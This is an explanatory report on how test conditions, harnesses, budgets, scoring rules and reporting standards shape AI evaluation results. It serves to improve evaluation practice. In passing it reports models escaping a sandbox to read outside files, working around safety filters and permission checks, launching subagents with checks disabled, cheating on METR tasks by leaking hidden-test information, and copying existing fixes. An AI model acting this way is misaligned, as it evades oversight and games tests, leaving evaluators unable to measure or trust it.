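# Disclosing test conditions and worst-case assumptions in AI evaluation reports

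## What an evaluation result is and what it depends on

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, or of the system around it, and people use its result to support a claim. Developers use these results to decide whether to release a model and to whom, and regulators and customers use them to judge its risks. Each result comes from testing one version of the model with particular surrounding software, a particular budget of time and computation, and protections against misuse either on or off. Changing any of these may change the result. Evaluators also make assumptions about their tests that they have not fully checked and that are sometimes false.

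Three questions follow for anyone who writes or reads evaluation reports. What should the evaluator disclose about the test? How should the evaluator report the worst case, which an average can hide? And how can disclosure give readers the right idea, when an evaluator can list every setting and still leave them with the wrong one?

### Who runs evaluations, and where the results appear

To evaluate an AI system, researchers give it a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Developers do most of this work on their own models. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its tests in-house for the model it released in September 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

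Governments also have institutes that test AI models. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The model completed one range in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members that pool their methods, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It has begun to issue guidance, starting with *Best Practice* (2026).

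The rest of the field consists of independent evaluators, including the nonprofits METR and SecureBio. METR tests how far models can automate AI research, among other things, and SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.

A developer usually publishes evaluation results in a model report, also known as a model card or system card, alongside a new model. Government institutes and some independent evaluators post findings on their own sites, and a developer may include an outsider's findings in its own report, as Anthropic did with METR's. These publications vary a great deal in how much they disclose about the test itself. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release and that it received four, which readers could not have learned from the findings alone. As NPR noted, AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions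 under which outside evaluators work, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the model card, a report of one or two pages in nine sections that breaks a model's results down by group and by condition. They presented it at a conference in January 2019, after researchers had found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women. They noted that electronics makers supply datasheets showing how a component performs under different test conditions, and that machine learning had nothing similar. They also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty. Model cards have since spread. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) covers some 32,000 of them, and Anthropic's card of September 2026 runs past 200 pages. Also in 2019, NeurIPS,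 a leading machine-learning conference, required authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist, which Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) reprinted in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*. Authors had to say whether they gave the exact number of evaluation runs, clear error bars and a description of how they ran the experiments. The item on explaining assumptions applied only to theoretical claims. Of the reviewers, 34% found the answers useful, and the organisers had no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

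### What one number can support

The rest of this report uses an invented example in which an evaluator gives a model 200 hacking tasks. The model has one attempt at each, its safeguards are on, and the test machine has no internet access. (Safeguards are measures that stop a model from doing or helping with harm, such as training it to refuse and filtering its inputs and outputs.) The model solves 82 tasks, and the evaluator reports a score of 41%.

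The safest claim is the narrow one that this version of the model, with these safeguards and this harness, solved 82 of these 200 tasks on the first try. The harness is the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and memory during the test.

A somewhat wider claim, about similar tasks under the same settings, is also reasonable but needs a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so another model that answers 87 correctly may be no better. The same calculation for 82 of 200 tasks gives about 34% to 48%. That range accounts only for chance in which tasks were included in the test. It does not account for different settings,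 and it means little if the 200 tasks are unrepresentative of hacking in general.

Several other claims sound close to the 41% and do not follow from it:

- That the model is unable to solve the other 118 tasks. With safeguards on, some failures may be refusals, and the score alone cannot separate a model that would not from a model that could not. The evaluator has to read the transcripts, or repeat the test with safeguards off.
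- That a persistent attacker would succeed on 41% of tasks. Suppose the model had an independent 41% chance at every task on every try. Ten tries would then solve 99.5% of the tasks. Suppose instead that it always solves the same 82 and never the others. Ten tries would still give 41%. A single attempt per task cannot tell these two models apart.
- That the safeguards stop 59% of attacks. Nobody in this test attacked the safeguards. The evaluator made plain requests, and a determined user would rephrase, disguise or split them up.
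- That the model could break into 41% of real companies. Real networks have defenders and monitoring, and the test tasks may have had neither.

The last of these is a failure of external validity, which is whether a result carries over from test conditions to the real world. Construct validity is separate and concerns whether the tasks measure what the claim is about. For example, two hundred puzzles about weak passwords would be a poor measure of "hacking", however carefully the evaluator ran them.

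What an evaluation result shows can depend heavily on the test conditions. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 built full working exploits against Firefox 147 in 245 of 250 trials, or 98%. The model started from crashes that an earlier Claude model had already found, in 50 categories with five trials each. It worked on Firefox's JavaScript engine in a container, without the process sandbox that confines malicious code or other defences that a user's browser would have. The next version of Firefox had already fixed the flaws. Because Anthropic reported these conditions with the score, readers can see that the 98% is strong evidence that the model can turn a known crash into an exploit of one exposed component, but weak evidence about its chances against an up-to-date browser on someone's laptop.

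Evaluators themselves are cautious about how far results apply beyond the settings of a test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results reveal much outside those specific settings. Yet he also thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. These positions are compatible because several narrow results can together support a broad claim if the conditions vary enough between them, which is one more reason to write the conditions down.

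### Conditions and assumptions

A test condition is a setting that the evaluator chose or observed. An assumption is something the evaluator takes to be true of the test without fully verifying it.

In the invented example, one attempt per task is a condition because the evaluator set the limit, and whether the harness kept to it can be checked in the logs. "No internet access" could be a condition or an assumption. An evaluator who switches off the network, then tries and fails to reach outside addresses from inside the test machine, has good grounds to call it a condition. If the evaluator only changed a line in a configuration file and didn't test the result, it is an assumption. The report would probably say "no internet access" in both cases, so readers need to know whether and how the evaluator checked.

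This matters more with a capable model, which may probe the limits of its sandbox, the isolated environment for the test. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability in its sandbox and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a report that said "the model could read only the files in its environment" would have presented a false assumption as a test condition.

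The 41% rests on other assumptions that are easier to overlook:

- The model did not meet the tasks or their solutions during training. If it did, the score is too high.
- Nobody left a solution file in the test environment. The International Network lists this among the loopholes that let models score well without solving the task.
- The company serving the model ran it at full quality. Some providers compress a model to save computation, and the evaluator may then measure a weaker version and report too low a score.
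- The grading is right, including any grading by another AI model.
- The model behaved as it would have outside a test.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is the hardest of these items to check. It may change how the model behaves, and the International Network warns that a model can have it without putting it into words, so a transcript that shows no sign of it does not rule it out. In an open statement that NPR quoted, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam wrote that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in situations where the models believe no one is watching.

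### Three kinds of claim, and which way is worse

Evaluators test for different things, and a result that supports one kind of claim can be badly misleading about another. A capability claim is about what a model can do, a propensity claim is about what it tends to do when it has a choice, and a safeguard claim is about whether the protections hold when someone tries to get past them. The labels vary slightly between sources. ISED uses capabilities, alignment and safeguards, while *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, divides risk assessment into two stages, capabilities and then mitigations.

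Anthropic's September card contains all three kinds and shows why they need different conditions. For capability, Anthropic ran the hacking tests on Mythos 5.1 with safeguards off. Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, has the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but on most interfaces its filters pass flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks. The hacking results for the two versions differ because of the safeguards, and both are correct.

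For propensity, Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, or launched subordinate agents with those checks disabled. For safeguards, Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's protections). How reassuring that result is depends on who searched for jailbreaks, for how long and with what tools.

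A finding about a model is easy to mistake for a finding about its safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent for coding and computer use, in which it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the result describes the model's own tendency to refuse, and the full set of protections would need a separate test.

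The worst case also depends on the claim. The table applies each claim to the invented hacking test and adds reliability, which matters to anyone who wants to depend on the model for work.

| Claim | How the hacking test would change | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Safeguards off, more attempts, better tools and prompts | Highest score |
| What it tends to do | Ordinary work in which hacking would be a shortcut nobody asked for | Most frequent bad behaviour |
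| Whether safeguards hold | Safeguards on, with skilled testers trying to get past them | Highest attack success |
| Whether it works reliably | Realistic use, with the same task repeated many times | Lowest score |

The proportion of attempts that succeed can measure both capability and reliability, and the same result can show that a model is capable but unreliable. In AISI's test on the harder range, the model completed 3 of 10 attempts. Someone worried about attackers should focus on the three successes, since an attacker who can try again may need only one, but the seven failures matter more to a security team that wants the model to test the team's defences every night.

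Allowing one attempt, keeping safeguards active and doing little elicitation (the effort to bring out the most a model can do) all tend to lower a hacking score. These conditions are cautious for testing a product's reliability, but in a test for danger they can make the model look safer than it is. As evidence about dangerous capability, the 41% is closer to a lower bound than to an upper bound.

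The worst result a model could produce depends on what the evaluator allows. If attempts, money and expert help are unlimited, "the worst the model could do" has no definite meaning. A worst case is the most harmful outcome within a stated range of conditions, such as up to ten attempts per task, safeguards off and a fixed computing budget. If an evaluator tests only some of the settings in that range, the others may produce a worse result than the worst one observed.

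## Which test conditions change the result

An evaluation has dozens of settings, too many to vary them all. Some shift a score by about a point, and one of the changes below shifts it by eighty points. It helps to know why a setting changed a score as well as by how much, because the reason suggests whether the setting would have a similar effect in a different test.

### How far a score moves when nothing changes

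Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent (a model that uses tools to work on a task over many steps) may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, using three models and two harnesses. The score from a single run through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used. The standard deviation, or how far runs typically fall from their average, exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting that should make word choice least random.

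A difference of two or three points between two single runs may be due to chance. Only a clearly larger difference can be attributed to a change in test conditions.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published two headline scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both scores were for the same model on the same games, but with different harnesses.

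Under the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations ("compaction") so that the model can keep using its earlier work. The full results, in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also cover different levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

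| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

The two headline scores differ in effort as well as harness, with 62.7% at max effort and 99.9% at high. At equal effort, scores on the two harnesses differ by 36 points at max, 45 at high and 80 at low. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every effort level, at roughly $17,000 to $23,000 each, against $26,000 to $50,000 on the Standard harness. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so the small differences within the Provider Adapter column probably mean nothing. Run-to-run variation as large as Bjarnason and colleagues found could not produce a 36-point gap.

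OpenAI had identified the likely mechanism two months earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the official harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported the gain only for both changes together, so how much each contributed is unknown, and it had an obvious interest in a better score for its own model.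 But ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with OpenAI's result. On the games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes).

OpenAI recommends that evaluators use the settings it deploys in its products. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a standardised approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from several companies under equal conditions, while the adapter is closer to what a customer gets. For claims about dangerous capability, the higher score matters more because a malicious customer can use the same features.

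A harness can also contain the skill the evaluator meant to measure in the model. In testing with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-crafted harness scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 environment and 0% on an unfamiliar one, according to The Decoder. The people who wrote the harness had presumably done part of the puzzle-solving themselves.

Leaving the harness out of a report can mislead readers. Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including TNW in its launch coverage, as it acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from the change of harness.

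### What the model can reach

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, audited attempts at SWE-bench Pro, another set of software bugs. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix instead of working one out in 63% of its successful solutions. After Cursor sealed the git history (the stored record of changes to the code) and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

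Cursor measured this on a benchmark it has a stake in, though it had little reason to exaggerate a 21-point fall in its own model's score. The restrictions also widened the gap between the two models from 12 points to 19, so an evaluator can't assume that a loose condition inflates every score equally.

### The scoring rule

Cursor prevented the shortcut, but an evaluator who finds shortcuts after the test has to decide how to count them. That decision alone can change the result more than twentyfold.

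METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the suite has over 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same kind of harness. METR says a model cheats when it gains from exploiting bugs in the test environment or from using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests.

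| How METR counts cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three figures come from the same attempts. If cheating counts as success, the model appears to solve so many of the long tasks that METR has to extrapolate its 50% point far beyond the longest task in the suite. If METR excludes the cheating attempts, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which makes the interval very wide. Counting cheating as failure, the seemingly cautious choice, may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheated on a task might have solved it honestly if the loophole had been closed.

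METR does not regard any of the three time-horizon figures as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI supplied those scores, so the conclusion is less well supported than it would be by a robust measurement. Because METR published all three figures, readers can see that the time horizon could not settle whether Sol had this capability.

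### Budget

The best recent figures suggest that a model solves more problems when more money is spent on it, although they don't separate the effect of larger budgets from that of more attempts. The research group Epoch AI tested five models on 68 mathematical conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. A model had one attempt, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets software check a proof. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68 and the other four models resolved none. Epoch then made more attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets, and the total rose to 5. All the attempts together used over $220,000 of computation, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*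 (2026).

A budget lowers a score by stopping attempts that would have succeeded later. Each of the three additional solutions cost more than $300, and the cheapest cost $363. Beyond some point, though, spending more produced no further solutions. Epoch tried 56 of the 63 remaining conjectures two to five times each, 172 attempts in all, and solved none.

Epoch varied the agent's set-up and the number of attempts as well as the budget, so the rise from 2 to 5 does not measure the effect of budget alone. Astra resolved two of the three additional conjectures in only one of three attempts, so the extra attempts probably also helped. For these reasons, Epoch does not treat the 5 as a benchmark score.

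Some attempts exceeded the $300 limit because Epoch's harness undercounted Astra's spending. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the harness used GPT-5.6 Sol's, which were about half as high. Attempts that ran to the limit actually cost $545 to $572. Epoch later recalculated every cost and excluded one solution that had cost $405. But when Astra had spent $300, its budget tool still showed about $140 remaining, so it may have paced its work differently, which Epoch could not correct for. The $20,000 figure seems to be the intended budget of 68 attempts at $300 each, since the run would have cost about $36,000 to $38,000 at Astra's actual prices.

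ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending on a run at $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost more. A report should therefore give the amount spent as well as the limit.

The 3% figure was also a poor predictor of how long the conjectures would stay open. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 had been resolved by October 29, 2026. Many of those resolutions came from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month.

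### Hardware and time limits

Few readers would think to ask how much memory the test machine had. Anthropic began looking into this when its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for AI agents, did not match the official leaderboard. Infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability, were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail.

*Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes how Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. The strictest setting gave each task exactly the memory and processing power that the benchmark recommends and stopped the task as soon as it used more. The loosest setting had no cap. The score was 6 points higher without a cap than under the strictest setting. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if resources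 had no effect.

Extra resources seem to affect results by preventing crashes and by letting the agent use approaches that tighter limits rule out. Under the strict setting, a momentary spike in memory was enough to kill a task, and infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks. At three times the recommended resources, the errors fell to 2.1%, but the score hardly changed because most of the tasks that had been crashing would have failed anyway. Above that level, the score rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by 1.6 points, apparently because more approaches became workable. On one statistical task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of standard data-science packages. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the machine runs out before the model starts writing its solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and don't need the memory,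 so a tight limit favours their approach.

The size of the effect depends on the tasks. Anthropic repeated the test on 227 SWE-bench problems, with ten attempts at each, and found that five times the memory added only 1.54 points. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their configurations. In a dangerous-capability test, a 6-point difference will often matter less than the harness or the budget, but an evaluator whose result is close to a threshold can't ignore it.

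Anthropic says that time limits also affect scores in some configurations, but it didn't measure the effect. It noticed that scores drift with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when its servers are busy, which would leave the agent fewer steps within a fixed time limit. Epoch's extra attempts include one clear case of a solution that a time limit would have cut off, Astra's longest successful attempt, which took 84 hours, 12 more than the benchmark allows.

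### Prompt wording and question format

METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, but it did not measure this. The effect is plausible, since a model told to "make the tests pass" may take a shortcut that "fix the bug without reading the tests" rules out. Wording can also lower a score by confusing the model or prompting a refusal. When the aim is to find the upper bound of a capability, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests adjusting prompts over successive runs to reduce both problems.

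The format of a question changes the score even for a model that knows nothing. In the hacking example, a model that guessed would score 25% if the evaluator asked which of four functions contains the flaw, but close to zero if the evaluator asked for a working exploit. Multiple choice also tests whether a model can recognise an answer, which is easier than producing one, so scores from the two formats aren't comparable.

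Whether to give every model the same prompt depends on the claim the evaluation is meant to support. The Network would always grade all models the same way, but it accepts different prompts when the aim is to learn what each model can do, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about a model's ability.

### Deciding which conditions to vary

The evaluator should start from the decision the score will inform. Suppose that in the invented hacking test, where the model solved 41% of 200 tasks, the developer will add restrictions before release if the score reaches 50%. Any condition that could add 9 points then matters a great deal. A condition that could add only one point doesn't matter, though it would if the first score had been 49%.

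Next, the evaluator should read the failed attempts and note how each one ended. This takes little effort and often shows which limits held the model back. All 66 of Astra's failures in the Epoch benchmark run ended at the spending limit, so budget was the obvious condition to vary. Crashed machines would point to the hardware, a model that kept rediscovering the same facts would point to the harness, and refusals would point to the prompt or the safeguards. The evaluator should also read the successes, since some will have used shortcuts.

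Before changing anything, the evaluator should repeat the original test to see how much the score moves by itself. Say that five runs give 41%, 38%, 43%, 40% and 42%. The average is 40.8% and the standard deviation, *s*, is about 1.9 points. If the evaluator runs each version of the test *n* times, chance differences between the two averages have a standard deviation of about *s*√(2/*n*). With five runs each this is 1.2 points, and a shift of more than twice that, about 2.4 points, is unlikely to be chance. With one run each the bar would be 5.4 points. (The wider margin of error for the choice of tasks does not apply here, because both versions use the same 200 tasks.)

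Then the evaluator changes one condition at a time, keeps everything else fixed, and runs the test five times again. The results might look like this:

| Change to the original test | Average score | Shift in points | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8% | – | – |
| Three times the memory | 41.6% | +0.8 | No |
| Five times the token budget | 45.3% | +4.5 | Yes |
| Harness that keeps the model's reasoning | 47.0% | +6.2 | Yes |

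The report can give the memory setting and add that tripling it produced no detectable shift. This doesn't show that memory has no effect, since five runs would probably miss a one-point shift. Budget and harness need more attention. Neither alone raises the score to 50%, but if their effects added up, the score would be 51.5% and the developer's decision would change. The evaluator has to test the two together and report the result along with the separate shifts. The International Network advises documenting each change the evaluator made, the reason for it, and its effect on the results.

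The effect of one test condition can depend on another, so adding up separately measured shifts is not a substitute for testing the conditions together. In the ARC-AGI-3 results, raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to max added 45 points on the Standard harness but less than 1 point on the Provider Adapter harness, because the model was already close to 100% there. Someone who had tested effort only with the adapter would have concluded that effort barely matters.

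### When there are too many combinations

Six conditions with two settings each make 64 combinations, and running each five times would take 320 runs. Changing one condition at a time takes 35 runs, including five of the original test, but it misses effects that appear only when several conditions change together.

An evaluator can test a different scoring rule without new runs by applying it to existing attempts, as METR did. The evaluator can also screen for large effects by running a random quarter of the tasks. The smaller sample roughly doubles the run-to-run spread, so the screen could still reveal a harness effect like the one on ARC-AGI-3 but would miss most hardware effects.

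Another approach is to change every condition at once in the direction that should raise the score. If the model still falls well short of 50%, the evaluator has some reason to stop there. If it passes 50%, the evaluator can restore the conditions one by one to find which ones raised the score. This works only if the evaluator guesses each direction correctly, and intuition can be wrong. On the Standard harness, for example, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort (35.2%) than with low effort (17.5%), although each setting was run only once, so some or all of the gap could be chance.

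Statisticians also use fractional factorial designs, which test a chosen subset of the possible combinations. Eight combinations are enough to estimate the separate effects of six conditions with two settings each, because each setting appears in half of the runs. However, the design cannot distinguish the effect of one condition from the joint effect of certain pairs. It is best for finding the two or three conditions that matter, which the evaluator can then test in full. Where there is good reason to expect a joint effect, as with harness and reasoning effort, or token budget and time limit, the evaluator should test that pair directly.

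An evaluator who can't afford to test a larger token budget can still narrow the claim from "the model solves 41% of these tasks" to "the model solves 41% of these tasks with one attempt, this harness and this token budget, and we did not test a larger budget". If most of the failed attempts ended at the token limit, the evaluator should report that too, because the score would probably rise with a larger budget.

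## What standards and laws require a report to state

Several organisations have published lists of the test settings that evaluators should report. Some are very detailed, but nearly all are voluntary. The US state laws that bind AI developers mostly require summaries of results, which a developer can supply without saying much about the test.

### STREAM

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published a reporting standard for benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. They think the standard would be fairly easy to extend to hacking, so it can also be applied to the invented test in which a model solved 41% of 200 hacking tasks.

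STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover the threat the test is relevant to (3 criteria), how the evaluators built and graded the test (9), elicitation (3), the model's performance (3), the human or other baseline (5), and how the developer interpreted the results (5). Some criteria are alternatives. If an AI model grades the answers and the report compares the score with that of human experts, the criteria about human graders and missing human baselines do not apply, which leaves 23.

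Each criterion has a minimum and some further details. A report earns half a point if it contains everything in the minimum, a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details, and zero if any part of the minimum is missing. Graders score each evaluation separately, except on interpretation, and count only what is in the model report itself. A developer who leaves out the human scores because the benchmark's own paper gives them therefore loses the points. Developers can withhold hazardous details without penalty if they show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include that party's attestation.

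Four of the criteria cover most of the test conditions that can move a score:

| Criterion | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the evaluators tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | If they tested only other versions, an estimate of how the released model's capabilities differ |
| Active safeguards | Which safeguards were on in each test, and whether the evaluators tried to get past them or used a model with reduced safeguards | How hard they tried (in hours, for example) or why they did not try, and how far refusals affected the result |
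| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling strategy, tools, harness and any fine-tuning (further training for the test) | Prompt design, with examples if possible, fine-tuning data, limits on time or tokens, and sampling settings such as temperature |
| Alternative test conditions | Results under major variations that matter for safety, such as different safeguards or tools, or a statement that the evaluators tested none | Summary statistics in the text, a table or a labelled graph, or an explanation of why there are none |

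A report that stated only "with safeguards on, one attempt per task and no internet access, the model solved 82 of 200 tasks" would score zero on all four, because it doesn't identify the model version, list the safeguards, describe the prompts and harness, or mention other test conditions. For the last of these, adding "we tested no alternative conditions" would earn half a point, and also giving a reason would earn the full point. A report can therefore get full credit there without giving any results from other conditions. McCaslin and colleagues intended STREAM to measure only the quality of reporting, and they warn that a report can meet the standard even if its evaluations are badly flawed.

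Resource limits have no criterion of their own and are instead listed among the details for full credit on elicitation. A report that never mentions a token limit can therefore still earn half a point. Since full credit requires only "all or most" of the details, a lenient grader might award the full point. That seems too generous, because resource limits can determine whether a model solves a problem at all.

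The criterion on model version matters partly because safeguards don't always lower a score. In two chemical and biological tests in the report for OpenAI's o1 model, the version with safeguards scored higher than the version without. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model never to refuse may have made it less capable. An evaluator who tested only the version without safeguards, assuming it was more dangerous, would have underestimated the capability. McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing both versions.

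STREAM also requires a report to state whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. For full credit, the report must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence and state whether the evaluators chose them before or after the test. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a score below 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test rules out expert-level skill, because novices score 60%, while a higher score means only that more testing is needed. The report must also disclose changes to a published benchmark. For its o3 report, for example, OpenAI turned the multiple-choice questions of one biology benchmark into open-ended ones, which made the test harder and more realistic, but its scores could no longer be compared with the published ones.

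When interpreting its results, the developer has to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long its staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they disagreed. Few of the other standards require nearly this much. If readers learn that the safety team had two days to consider the results, they can reasonably put less weight on its judgment.

Some details are required only "where applicable", which is a weakness. McCaslin and colleagues concede that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a developer has ignored such a requirement. For example, if a report doesn't mention refusals, the reader can't know whether there were none or whether nobody counted them.

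### Two changes in one row

STREAM comes with sample text for each criterion. The sample for alternative test conditions is a table of results for an imaginary model:

| Harness | Resource limit | Sampling | Mean score (95% confidence interval) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 47.3% (42.1–52.5) | 68.8% |
| Improved | 8,000 tokens, 45 seconds | Mean of 5 runs | 52.6% (47.9–57.3) | 71.2% |
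| Improved | Extended | Best of 5 | 63.7% (58.9–68.5) | 81.9% |

The table is much better than reporting only 47.3%, because readers can immediately see that the model is capable of more than its standard score suggests. The reason is less clear from the table.

Between the top two rows only the harness changes, so the 5.3-point gain can be assigned to the harness if it is real. It may not be. The intervals imply standard errors of about 2.7 and 2.4 points. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(2.7² + 2.4²), or about 3.6 points, and the 95% interval for the gain runs from roughly −2 to +12. (Both rows presumably use the same questions, and a question-by-question comparison could narrow that range, but the table doesn't contain one.)

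The last row adds another 11.1 points, which is too large to be chance by the same calculation. In this row, the model gets a higher resource limit at the same time as the evaluators switch from averaging five runs to taking the best of five answers.

Taking the best of several answers can raise a score even if the model has become no more capable on any single try. The size of the increase depends, as with ten tries at the hacking tasks, on whether the model succeeds at random or always on the same questions. If each answer is either right or wrong, a model that scores 52.6% on single tries would score 97.6% (1 − 0.474⁵) on the best of five if it succeeds at random, and still 52.6% if it always succeeds on the same questions. The change in sampling alone could therefore add between 0 and 45 points, so it might account for all of the 11.1-point increase or none of it.

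The safeguard the developer needs depends on what produced the gain. A cap on tokens per request might contain the risk if the higher limit produced it, but would do little if repeated sampling did. In that case, the developer would need to watch for users who ask the same question many times. Adding two rows to the existing ones would show each effect separately and whether the two reinforce each other. One row would give the mean of five runs with the extended limit, and the other the best of five with the standard limit.

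STREAM's own rules also support this, since a change of sampling strategy alone typically doesn't count as an alternative test condition. The number of runs is also unclear. The table gives five runs for the 47.3%, while another of STREAM's samples gives ten for the same score and interval. These figures are invented and nothing depends on them, but if specialists make such mistakes in illustrative examples, people will make them in real reports written to meet a release date.

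### Guidance from government bodies

In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) wrote the draft, drawing on its work with US AI companies. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also from NIST, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. They cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

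NIST took comments on its draft of NIST AI 800-2 until March 31, 2026, and appears not to have finished it. A list of AI news from NIST in mid-November 2026 included two later documents in the series, NIST AI 800-3 (on statistical models for test results) and 800-4, but no final 800-2.

The part on reporting contains three practices, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) goes through in turn:

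- Evaluators should analyse results statistically and report the uncertainty. The draft cautions that the analysis may leave out prompt format and the task environment, although both can shift a score.
- They should share details and data, and consider publishing results for individual test items as well as totals. The draft lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice.
- They should qualify their claims.

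The caution about prompt format is worth repeating in a report, because a reader who sees "41%, plus or minus 7" could easily think the 7 points also account for a different prompt or harness.

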